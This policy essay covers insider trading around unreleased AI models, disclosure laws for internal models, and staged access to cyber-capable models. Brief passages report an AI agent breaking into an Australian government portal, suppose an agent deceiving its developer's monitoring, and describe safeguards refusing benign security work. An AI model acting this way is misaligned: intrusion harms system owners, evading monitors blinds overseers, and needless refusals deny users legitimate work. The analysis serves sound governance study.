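Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each. Most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

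Mills's report on employees' fears about unreleased models appeared five days later. An employee who sold shares on the first day while knowing of a serious, unpublished problem with a model would have risked breaking the oldest insider-trading rule, unless Anthropic had already told investors about the problem. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

The listing also brings Anthropic under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. A listed company that deliberately gives material information to investors or market professionals must give it to the public at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must usually publish it within about 24 hours. Anthropic's chief executive therefore cannot describe an unreleased model's abilities to a fund manager and leave the public to learn of them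 at launch.

Regulation FD lets a company share secrets with people who expressly agree to keep them, so Anthropic can still give METR or a Glasswing partner early access to a model under an NDA. But some partners are also investors. Google and Amazon each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Those companies now have to keep what their engineers learn from an unreleased model away from the people who decide when to trade Anthropic's shares.

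The listing does not oblige Anthropic to announce every important model. American companies may generally keep material facts secret until they must disclose them in a filing, as long as they don't tell half-truths. Regulation FD mainly governs who hears first, so it could shorten the disclosure lag for small investors without shortening it for a hospital that needs to repair its software.

OpenAI has ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Regulation FD therefore doesn't apply to it, but the ban on securities fraud does, including when its employees sell their private shares. Its employees can also now trade shares in their main competitor, Anthropic. One who bets against Anthropic because she knows OpenAI is about to release a much better model would be doing roughly what Panuwat did.

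### Do insiders' trades help everyone else?

Henry Manne, an American law professor, defended insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that it moves prices towards their true value sooner. Suppose a share costs $100 and will fall to $80 when bad news comes out. If insiders' sales push the price down to $92 before the news, someone who buys at that price loses $12 instead of $20. Manne also thought that trading profits were a good way to reward people who create something valuable. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, made a similar case, praising his site for giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

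Some evidence suggests that Manne was right about prices. Lisa Meulbroek's 1992 study of illegal trades detected by the SEC found that almost half of the rise in share prices before takeover announcements came on days when insiders traded. But Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk's 2002 study of 103 countries found that companies could raise money more cheaply after a country first prosecuted someone for insider trading. Passing a law without enforcing it made no clear difference. Countries that start prosecuting may also improve their markets in other ways, so the prosecutions may not explain the whole effect.

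Manne's argument is stronger for launch dates than for dangers. People may learn from a rising price on Polymarket that a model is coming, but a hospital can't learn from a falling share price that its software has a flaw, much less which program to fix. Insiders who can trade also have a reason to delay an announcement until they have finished buying, and they can profit from a company's failures as easily as from its successes.

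Critics of insider trading usually complain that it is unfair or that it betrays the employer. It is unfair because outsiders cannot learn about an unreleased model by working harder, which was also the weakness in applying *Laidlaw v. Organ* to early access. Simply knowing more than the other trader is not enough to make a trade unfair, since a diligent analyst may know more than her customers. Defenders reply that whoever bought the insider's shares wanted to buy anyway and would have paid someone else about the same price. That is often true, but the insider still avoids a loss by passing it to someone who had no way to learn what the insider knew.

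The betrayal argument explains American law better than the fairness argument does. An employee who bets on a launch date uses information that belongs to her employer for her own gain, and her bets may reveal its plans to rivals who watch the market. If her employer permitted the bets, she would not be betraying it, but the people betting against her would still not know what she knows. The fairness argument explains why her employer should not permit such bets.

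### Gains that no rule covers

An AI company could bet against security firms before announcing its own model. The misappropriation theory would not forbid this, because the company would be using its own information, and on Kronman's argument it may profit from that information because it paid to produce it. In 2016, the security company MedSec did something similar after finding flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Without first telling the manufacturer, it took the flaws to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares, publicised the flaws and shared its profits with MedSec. US regulators later confirmed that some devices were vulnerable. The warning was useful, but patients heard it before anyone had a fix. An AI company that made such bets would gain from alarming the public, so it should promise not to make them.

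Employees also gain from knowledge too general to be a secret about any particular company. An employee who has used unreleased models for a year may conclude that AI will replace most translators sooner than the public expects. She might talk her son out of a translation degree, take a job at a robotics company, or move her savings into a fund that owns hundreds of technology firms. Insider-trading law does not cover the first two decisions and is very unlikely to apply to the third.

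Forbidding these choices would be unreasonable. She can postpone a share sale until the news is public, but she cannot forget what she knows each time she makes a family decision. Her son's choice of degree also takes nothing from anyone else.

Selling a translation agency would be different, because the buyer would bear the loss she escaped. If the sale involved no shares, insider-trading law would not protect him, and he might have little claim against her unless she had misled him. She could still tell him that she works in AI and expects the trade to shrink, which would warn him fairly without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

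## What should companies have to disclose about unreleased models?

Insider-trading law bars people from trading on what they know about an unreleased model, but it seldom makes a company reveal anything. Newer laws in California and the European Union require AI companies to report some of the risks of models they use internally, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Most of these reports go to officials in confidence.

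### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company that rarely assesses its models will have little to summarise, but it must still follow its published framework.

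The public gets a report on a model only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year, and let METR test it, without publishing a report. But if Anthropic's Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software before the announcement on 7 April, a public report was arguably due when they got access.

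Developers must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's wording, as the amended text from the New York State Senate shows, but it requires faster reporting. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with no duty to report until an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version is better because a company cannot delay its report by investigating slowly.

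New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules requiring further reports or publication, so the state could make companies tell the public more without passing another law.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Kwon and Casper explain that the act refers only to general-purpose models that a company places on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Most internal models would probably qualify, because staff connect them to code and other tools. This reading is untested, and it might not cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

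Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies for early access to models, not reports about them. It is voluntary and expressly rules out a licensing system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The government could have a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order also provides for confidentiality, according to the wording quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the details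 (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order lets the director of the NSA choose which models are eligible and includes no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

The order does nothing about a model that a company never plans to release, because the 30 days count back from a release. Even when a release is planned, officials might get access later than the company's staff. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement, so a government that got the full 30 days would have seen it 12 days after the staff did.

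| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | What must a company report? | How fast? | To whom? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months or on the company's own schedule; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; in emergencies, a suitable authority | Only anonymous totals, yearly from 2027 |
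| RAISE Act | Yes | The same | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Department of Financial Services; in emergencies, a suitable authority | Only anonymous totals, yearly from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, in most cases | A safety framework; serious incidents; a detailed report once a model is on the market | Incidents in 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Summaries at most |
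| Executive order | Only before a planned release | Nothing; companies may offer access | Up to 30 days before wider release | Federal government | No |

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU's rules and a proposed federal law, and found that all four leave gaps in scope, timing and information.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain in their frameworks how they review the risks before using a model "extensively internally". Neither act defines "extensively", so companies largely decide which internal uses count. The word could describe ten engineers who run a model all day, or a thousand employees who each ask it one question a week.

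Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does. They could begin when staff rely on its work, when it can reach sensitive systems or when it has fewer safeguards than the public version. Regulators would struggle to check any of this from outside. They could more easily check a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run the model, but a model can use a great deal of computing power for harmless work and very little to break into a bank. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California has to settle such questions as it puts its act into practice, and that its choices will affect policy in other states and countries.

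Companies change internal models constantly but report on them only at intervals. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more, yet the company could have judged each change too small to report. The EU's Code asks for a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the company decides what is material. Summaries are normally due every three months, so they can also miss the whole period when a model is secret. If staff start using a model six weeks before it is announced, as with Mythos Preview, both events could fall between two summaries.

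Officials depend on companies to tell them which unreleased models exist. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it and researchers test it, but officials get no such information about an internal model. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a model's code and training data, but they would first have to know the model existed. New York's register will identify the companies that build large models, but it won't list their models.

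Officials also can't easily check what they receive, since both state laws require summaries, not the test results behind them. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the results too, and fining companies in proportion to their revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company with these duties. New York can fine repeat offenders $3 million.

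Public documents are easier to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is only an allegation, but the group could make it only because it could compare OpenAI's promises with what the company had published, which nobody outside government can do with a confidential summary.

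### Would the law have covered the Medicare incident?

An OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI had documented this by 12 August. SB 53 was in force at the time. The RAISE Act was not, but it uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone gets at a model's weights (its adjustable values) without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result. Nobody has suggested that this happened.
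- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. Unauthorised access to a statistics portal is nowhere near the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury. OpenAI may have lost control of its agent, but there were no reports of injuries.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count. Accounts of the incident describe an agent breaking into someone else's system, not deceiving OpenAI.

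Based on the known facts, neither act would have required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI might have mentioned it in a quarterly summary if the company thought it affected its assessment of catastrophic risk, but the summary would have been confidential.

Suppose the agent had also tricked OpenAI's monitoring system, and the company accepted that this made a catastrophe more likely. If OpenAI had discovered this on 12 August, the RAISE Act would have required a report by 15 August and SB 53 by 27 August. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September.

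Even so, the report would have gone to officials in California or New York. Neither state's act requires a company to tell the owner of the system its model broke into. California's office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the act does not mention foreign governments. The public could not have asked to see the report either, because both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. At most, Australians would have seen the incident counted in an annual total that didn't name OpenAI.

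The EU's Code comes closer to covering a case like this because its definition of a serious incident includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one dies. It is unclear whether this breach was serious enough to qualify.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI agents either, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, calls that a mistake. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that in August the company proposed requiring companies to monitor for models that bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. But even this wording might not cover the Medicare incident, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

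A simpler rule would require a company whose model enters a system without permission to tell the system's owner within a few days of finding out. The owner can check its own records and may discover damage that the company can't see. Companies could fairly object that agents run billions of times and that many intrusions will be trivial. But OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations by October, so such notices are evidently practical.

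### Testing and reporting on internal models

METR argued in 2025 that companies should test a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally, rather than just before release. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, before most staff could use the model, was a modest version of this. Such a test can catch a model that is dangerous from the start, but not one that becomes dangerous later, after the retraining and new tools that worry Kwon and Casper.

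Apollo Research's 2025 primer focuses more on what happens after staff have the model. It proposes rules on who may use a model and for what, a body to oversee them, and regular reports to selected outsiders. A company's own staff can provide oversight quickly and protect its secrets, but they may hesitate to stop a project their managers want. Apollo therefore has good reason to want outsiders involved too, though as an evaluator it would also gain work from this.

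The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed in 2026 that developers update their risk reports whenever something undermines their safety case for a model. Charnock and colleagues explain that the length of each report would depend on how much had changed. A big jump in ability would call for a full report, while a quarter with little change might need only a page confirming the last one. This would avoid unnecessary paperwork. The proposal's weakness is that each company decides whether its own safety case still holds, and it may not want to look for evidence against it.

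Charnock and his colleagues would therefore add a deadline. A company would report after any significant change in how it uses its models or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. It would also report important new uses, even if it thought its safety case covered them.

They apply this to any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as writing its training code, even if customers can use the same model. That is sensible, because a model with access to a company's training systems can damage them whether or not it is on sale. They sort the proposed disclosures into four categories:

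| Category | What a company would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of coding and AI research; the share of computing power spent on running internal models; any big lead over public models, for example in hacking | Outsiders can see how fast internal models are improving | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | What tasks models do; whether they work alone for minutes, hours or days; what share of changes to training systems an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Rivals copy working methods; the company attracts bad publicity |
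| Safety measures | How the company monitors models; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; scores on tests for misbehaviour | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn what to avoid |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many staff have access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge the risk from insiders | The company avoids looking for problems it would have to reveal |

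If companies won't disclose all of this, Charnock and his colleagues would start with four items: what worrying behaviour a company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safety measures it uses, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews.

#### Rivals and thieves

Some of these disclosures could help rivals and thieves much more than others. A rival that learned a company had suddenly moved half its computing power to internal models might guess that it had made a breakthrough, and hurry to catch up. A thief would learn which company had something worth stealing. Neither would gain much from learning that a company forbids staff to let a model change its own weights.

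Charnock and his colleagues would have companies publish general descriptions and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Sharing details can improve security. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But regulators and evaluators can leak information or have it stolen, so they should hold only what they need. An official may need to know that a company has tested its monitoring and what the tests found, but probably doesn't need a copy of the monitoring software.

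#### The cost of reporting

Charnock and his colleagues don't estimate what reporting would cost, but they expect most of the cost to come at the beginning, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a routine, since later reports can reuse existing test results. That is plausible for companies that already write long system cards. SB 53's revenue threshold also spares small companies from most of these duties.

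The greater risk of mandatory disclosure may be that companies test less, or choose easier tests, to avoid reporting bad results. Reporting confidentially to a regulator reduces this temptation but does not remove it, because the regulator can also react badly to poor results. Requiring certain tests, whatever the company expects them to show, would be a better protection.

#### Figures that mislead

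Numbers about internal models can be accurate but misleading. Suppose experts review 90 per cent of the changes an internal model makes to a company's training code. If the model goes from making 1,000 changes a week to making 10,000, the review rate can stay at 90 per cent while the number of unreviewed changes rises from 100 to 1,000. The company should publish both the review rate and the number of unreviewed changes, and say how long reviewers spend on each change.

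Anthropic has disclosed that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and his colleagues. Readers need to know what such a figure measures. If a model makes coding four times as fast, and coding takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's week, a week's work still takes 0.7 weeks:

0.6 + (0.4 ÷ 4) = 0.7

The researcher would then be about 1.4 times as fast overall, not four times.

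A false statement about an internal model will embarrass a company only if someone finds out. Charnock and his colleagues are therefore too optimistic in thinking that companies have little reason to lie in their reports because a written record could embarrass them later. SB 53 and the RAISE Act help somewhat by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company whose tests found a serious risk of catastrophe therefore cannot legally tell the public that they found none. Both acts also let companies redact the documents they must publish, but generally require them to describe what kind of information is missing and why, which some of OpenAI's outside testers could not do.

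### Is it enough to tell the government?

Companies can argue that a confidential report gives the public most of the protection it needs. Officials can read details that would be dangerous to publish, and a company may be franker with them than with the press. California's legislature accepted this argument when it exempted the reports from the public-records law, because it found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

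This argument is convincing for the details of an attack but much weaker for the general facts. The FDA had the results of the antidepressant trials, and doctors still prescribed the drugs without those results. An official who learns that an internal model can break into banking software can't repair every bank's computers. Under SB 53, California's office can only review the reports and pass them on, and it can't order a company to stop using a model that alarms it. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the act.

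A company that sends officials a report on an internal model that is well ahead of anything on sale should also have to publish a short notice. In it, the company should have to name the field in which the model is ahead, give a date for publishing more, and disclose whether an outsider has tested the model. New York's new office could probably require such notices under its power to make rules, but California would have to amend SB 53.

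## How should a powerful model be released in stages?

A company can tell the public about a powerful model long before it lets the public use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, and later proposals for staged release draw heavily on that experiment.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes but released only the smallest, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The other three followed over the next 264 days.

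| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published a paper and samples from the largest version |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two largest versions with selected researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting the model's text |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, considered how soon other groups would copy the model, and asked outside researchers to study it. Cornell University researchers had people rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised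 about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but the company thought this rate was too low for the detector to be relied on alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The credibility scores are a good example of what a company can learn from releasing a model in stages. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised the score by only 0.19 points, so the last release probably didn't make fake news much more convincing. But OpenAI had not said in advance what score, or how much misuse, would make it stop.

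Many researchers disliked the approach. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. By November a determined spammer could get a similar model elsewhere, and OpenAI said it had continued its staged release partly to give others a complete example.

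OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of the stages either, because people downloaded each version and ran it on their own computers.

### From sizes to groups of users

Irene Solaiman was the lead author of OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), written after she had moved to Hugging Face, she describes six levels of access:

1. Fully closed, when only the developer can use the model.
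2. Gradual or staged release.
3. Hosted access, usually through a website.
4. Access through an API.
5. Downloadable, when anyone can run the model themselves.
6. Fully open, when the developer also publishes the training data and code.

Solaiman argues that no release level suits every model. A closed model is harder for criminals to misuse, but outsiders can't examine it, and its developer gains power over everyone who needs it. Staged release is a slightly awkward second level because it describes movement between the others. GPT-2 went from nearly closed to downloadable in nine months, while GPT-4's release stopped at API access.

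In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford University, proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely. A developer can then control what people do with the model, prevent them from copying or altering it, and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it.

A third proposal was to give some people better access on purpose. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report by Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this "differential access" and applied it to AI that helps with cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Developers would promote low-risk abilities to everyone and distribute medium-risk ones under controls, with priority for certain defenders. They would withhold the most dangerous abilities by default, though defenders would still benefit where possible.

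By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all doing something like this, keeping their most capable models on servers they or their cloud partners controlled and letting selected defenders use them first. The IAPS team behind the report was only partly satisfied, writing in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences at the organisations that most needed them. A rural hospital with no security engineer, for example, gains little from permission to use a model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the US government to set up its own programme because they consider the companies' efforts too limited.

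The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that finding and patching bugs is a more effective strategy than tiered access. It is right that attackers need bugs and that defenders still have to find and patch them, as they did before AI. But the two strategies don't conflict, since the main reason for letting defenders use a model first is to give them time to patch.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026

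OpenAI's programme for security workers, Daybreak, has had two tiers since 10 August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained for riskier work, such as building an attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

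OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent for Red users. Blue is mainly for other tasks and may still be useful for those, but it gives almost no help with requests like these.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and said all approved Red customers would get it "over the coming weeks". The first users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. On 30 November OpenAI still required Red customers to get separate approval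 for the model.

Anthropic still releases its strongest models in pairs, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public gets Fable 5.2, which has more safeguards, while only vetted security and life-sciences organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older verification programme and created three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the safeguards from different tiers, giving it five attempts at each of ten complicated cyber operations. The results below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

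| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewing and patching one's own code | No application needed | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks | Organisations | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and payment networks | A few organisations, vetted with the US government | Not reported | Not reported |

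Anthropic also gives some customers the results of a model's work without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone who can only receive a suggested patch has much less chance to misuse Mythos than someone who can give it instructions. This approach extends Shevlane's idea, and it might suit the rural hospital better than any of the tiers.

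Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to security partners in its Fairwind programme. Google vetted the organisations, limited access to approved teams and banned them from sharing or reselling it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google had not announced a date for the public release, which came on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

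The public therefore waited 13 days for Argon, as long as it had waited for GPT-5.6 Sol. A good security team could find many flaws in that time, but software makers usually get 90 days to fix them. A stage this short is more useful for testing a model's safeguards on a small group than for giving defenders a head start.

### What moves a user or a model to the next stage?

Anthropic publishes the most about how users qualify. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. The firm must also meet security requirements, including background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets the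 conditions.

In October Anthropic's help page listed five considerations that could lead the company to refuse an applicant, including the legal environment an organisation works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. By early December Anthropic had removed the list, so applicants could no longer learn from the page that these considerations mattered.

OpenAI publishes only general selection factors, such as identity checks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the kinds of defender Google prioritizes, including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported in July that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier security model.

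The rules for moving a model to the next stage are much vaguer. Google was strengthening Argon's safeguards before the wider release, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model*, but didn't announce what result would be good enough. OpenAI gave all Red customers GPT-5.6-Cyber on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber to a few. This suggests an unwritten rule that a model goes to more people once its successor arrives. That makes some sense, because attackers' tools will have improved by then too, but it ties a safety decision to the company's launch schedule.

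A published test result would be better, though even a perfect score can be misleading. If safeguards block all n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For Anthropic's 50 blocked attempts, that is 6 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than this because the 50 attempts covered only ten tasks, and an attacker would keep rephrasing a request until something worked.

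### Security researchers with the weaker version

Many security researchers complain that safeguards stop them doing their jobs. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code refused, with a message that he seemed to be breaking the usage policy. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

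Approval does not always solve the problem. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers told TechCrunch in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers. Attackers can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and remove its safeguards. The best downloadable models are weaker than the best restricted ones, but a weaker model that answers is more useful than a stronger one that refuses 98 per cent of the time.

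Delays hurt most in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* includes a comment that the people responding to the attack on Hugging Face could not use the leading models. A two-week review would also have been too slow to help them.

Individuals have a separate complaint, because they cannot apply for either company's tier for offensive testing. The companies can reasonably argue that an organisation is able to check its employees, control their computers and notice if one disappears with a password. But some excellent researchers work alone. A university, or a company that pays for reports of flaws, could vouch for them and supervise their access.

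Users should at least know when they are getting a weaker version. Anthropic apologised in June after a backlash over what critics called a "silent downgrade" of Fable 5, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. A researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has limited an answer may conclude that her software has no flaws.

### Six norms for staged release

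The technology site Xataka (2026) compares the new way of releasing models to drug trials and arms sales. It objects that AI companies decide who gets a model using criteria that no outsider can audit. Six norms would address this and other complaints. Those marked "inference" in the table extend an existing practice or complaint and are not established proposals for staged release.

| Norm | Who proposed it | What failure it answers | What it costs |
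|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the selection criteria | Inference from Xataka's complaint | A company can favour investors or friends | Impostors learn what to put on the form |
| Allow an appeal | Longpre and colleagues, for suspended researchers; inference for rejected applicants | Companies refuse people who qualify | Staff time, and a second chance for impostors |
| Set a time limit | Inference from deadlines for software flaws | "Coming weeks" can become months | The model may still be dangerous when time runs out |
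| Disclose the cohort | Inference from the secrecy of the GPT-5.6 preview | Nobody can see who has an advantage | Attackers learn whom to target |
| Share findings | Gottheimer, for Glasswing partners | Small organisations keep flaws that large ones know about | Details may reach attackers before a fix |
| Get an outside check | War on the Rocks, for access; CEPS, for testing | The company judges its own model and its own choices | Delay, and more people who could leak secrets |

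IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* notes that the institute's 2025 report already gives developers guidance on selecting defenders. To follow the first norm, a company could start from that guidance and publish its own version.

Anthropic has already tried offering appeals. In July, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered them an appeal form. By December, the equivalent help page said rejected applicants could reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a document, but it does less for someone whose application the company misunderstood, unless a different person reads it the second time.

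A time limit should end one group's exclusive access, but it shouldn't force a company to sell a dangerous model. When the limit expires, the company could release the model, let in more vetted users, or explain publicly why it will do neither.

Disclosing who is in the cohort is harder because some Glasswing partners feared that attackers would target them. A company could name most members and give only the sector and country of those at unusual risk. It should always name members that have invested in it, since their selection is the most open to suspicion.

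Gottheimer mostly wanted Anthropic to let its partners share their findings, and Anthropic now does. A duty to share them would go further than permission, because a partner that is free to warn a competitor may prefer not to. Anthropic could make continued access depend on partners reporting flaws to whoever can fix them.

For the outside check, an article in War on the Rocks proposes giving qualified American defenders verified, logged and auditable access to the strongest tools. An auditor could then see who used a model and for what. It also calls for emergency access after a major incident, which would have addressed the complaint about Hugging Face. The EU testing that CEPS wants would still be useful, because an auditor may learn little from the logs about whether the model's safeguards work.

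### A release schedule for an invented model

Suppose a developer trains Sieve, an invented model that finds flaws in software. In tests it turns 30 of 50 known flaws into working attacks, compared with two of 50 for the developer's public model. The company could release it like this:

| Day | Who gets access | What must happen first | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 staff and an outside evaluator | Sieve passes a safety check in a sealed test system | Within a week: the field in which Sieve is ahead, the evaluator's name and the date of the next notice |
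| 30 | 60 makers of widely used software, including competitors, and several national cybersecurity agencies | The evaluator confirms that the company can detect misuse | Selection criteria, how to appeal, the members, and the date when restricted access ends |
| 60 | 600 more organisations and 200 independent researchers | The company has dealt with any leaks, and software makers can keep up with the reports | Numbers of flaws found and fixed, false alarms, rejected applicants and cases of misuse |
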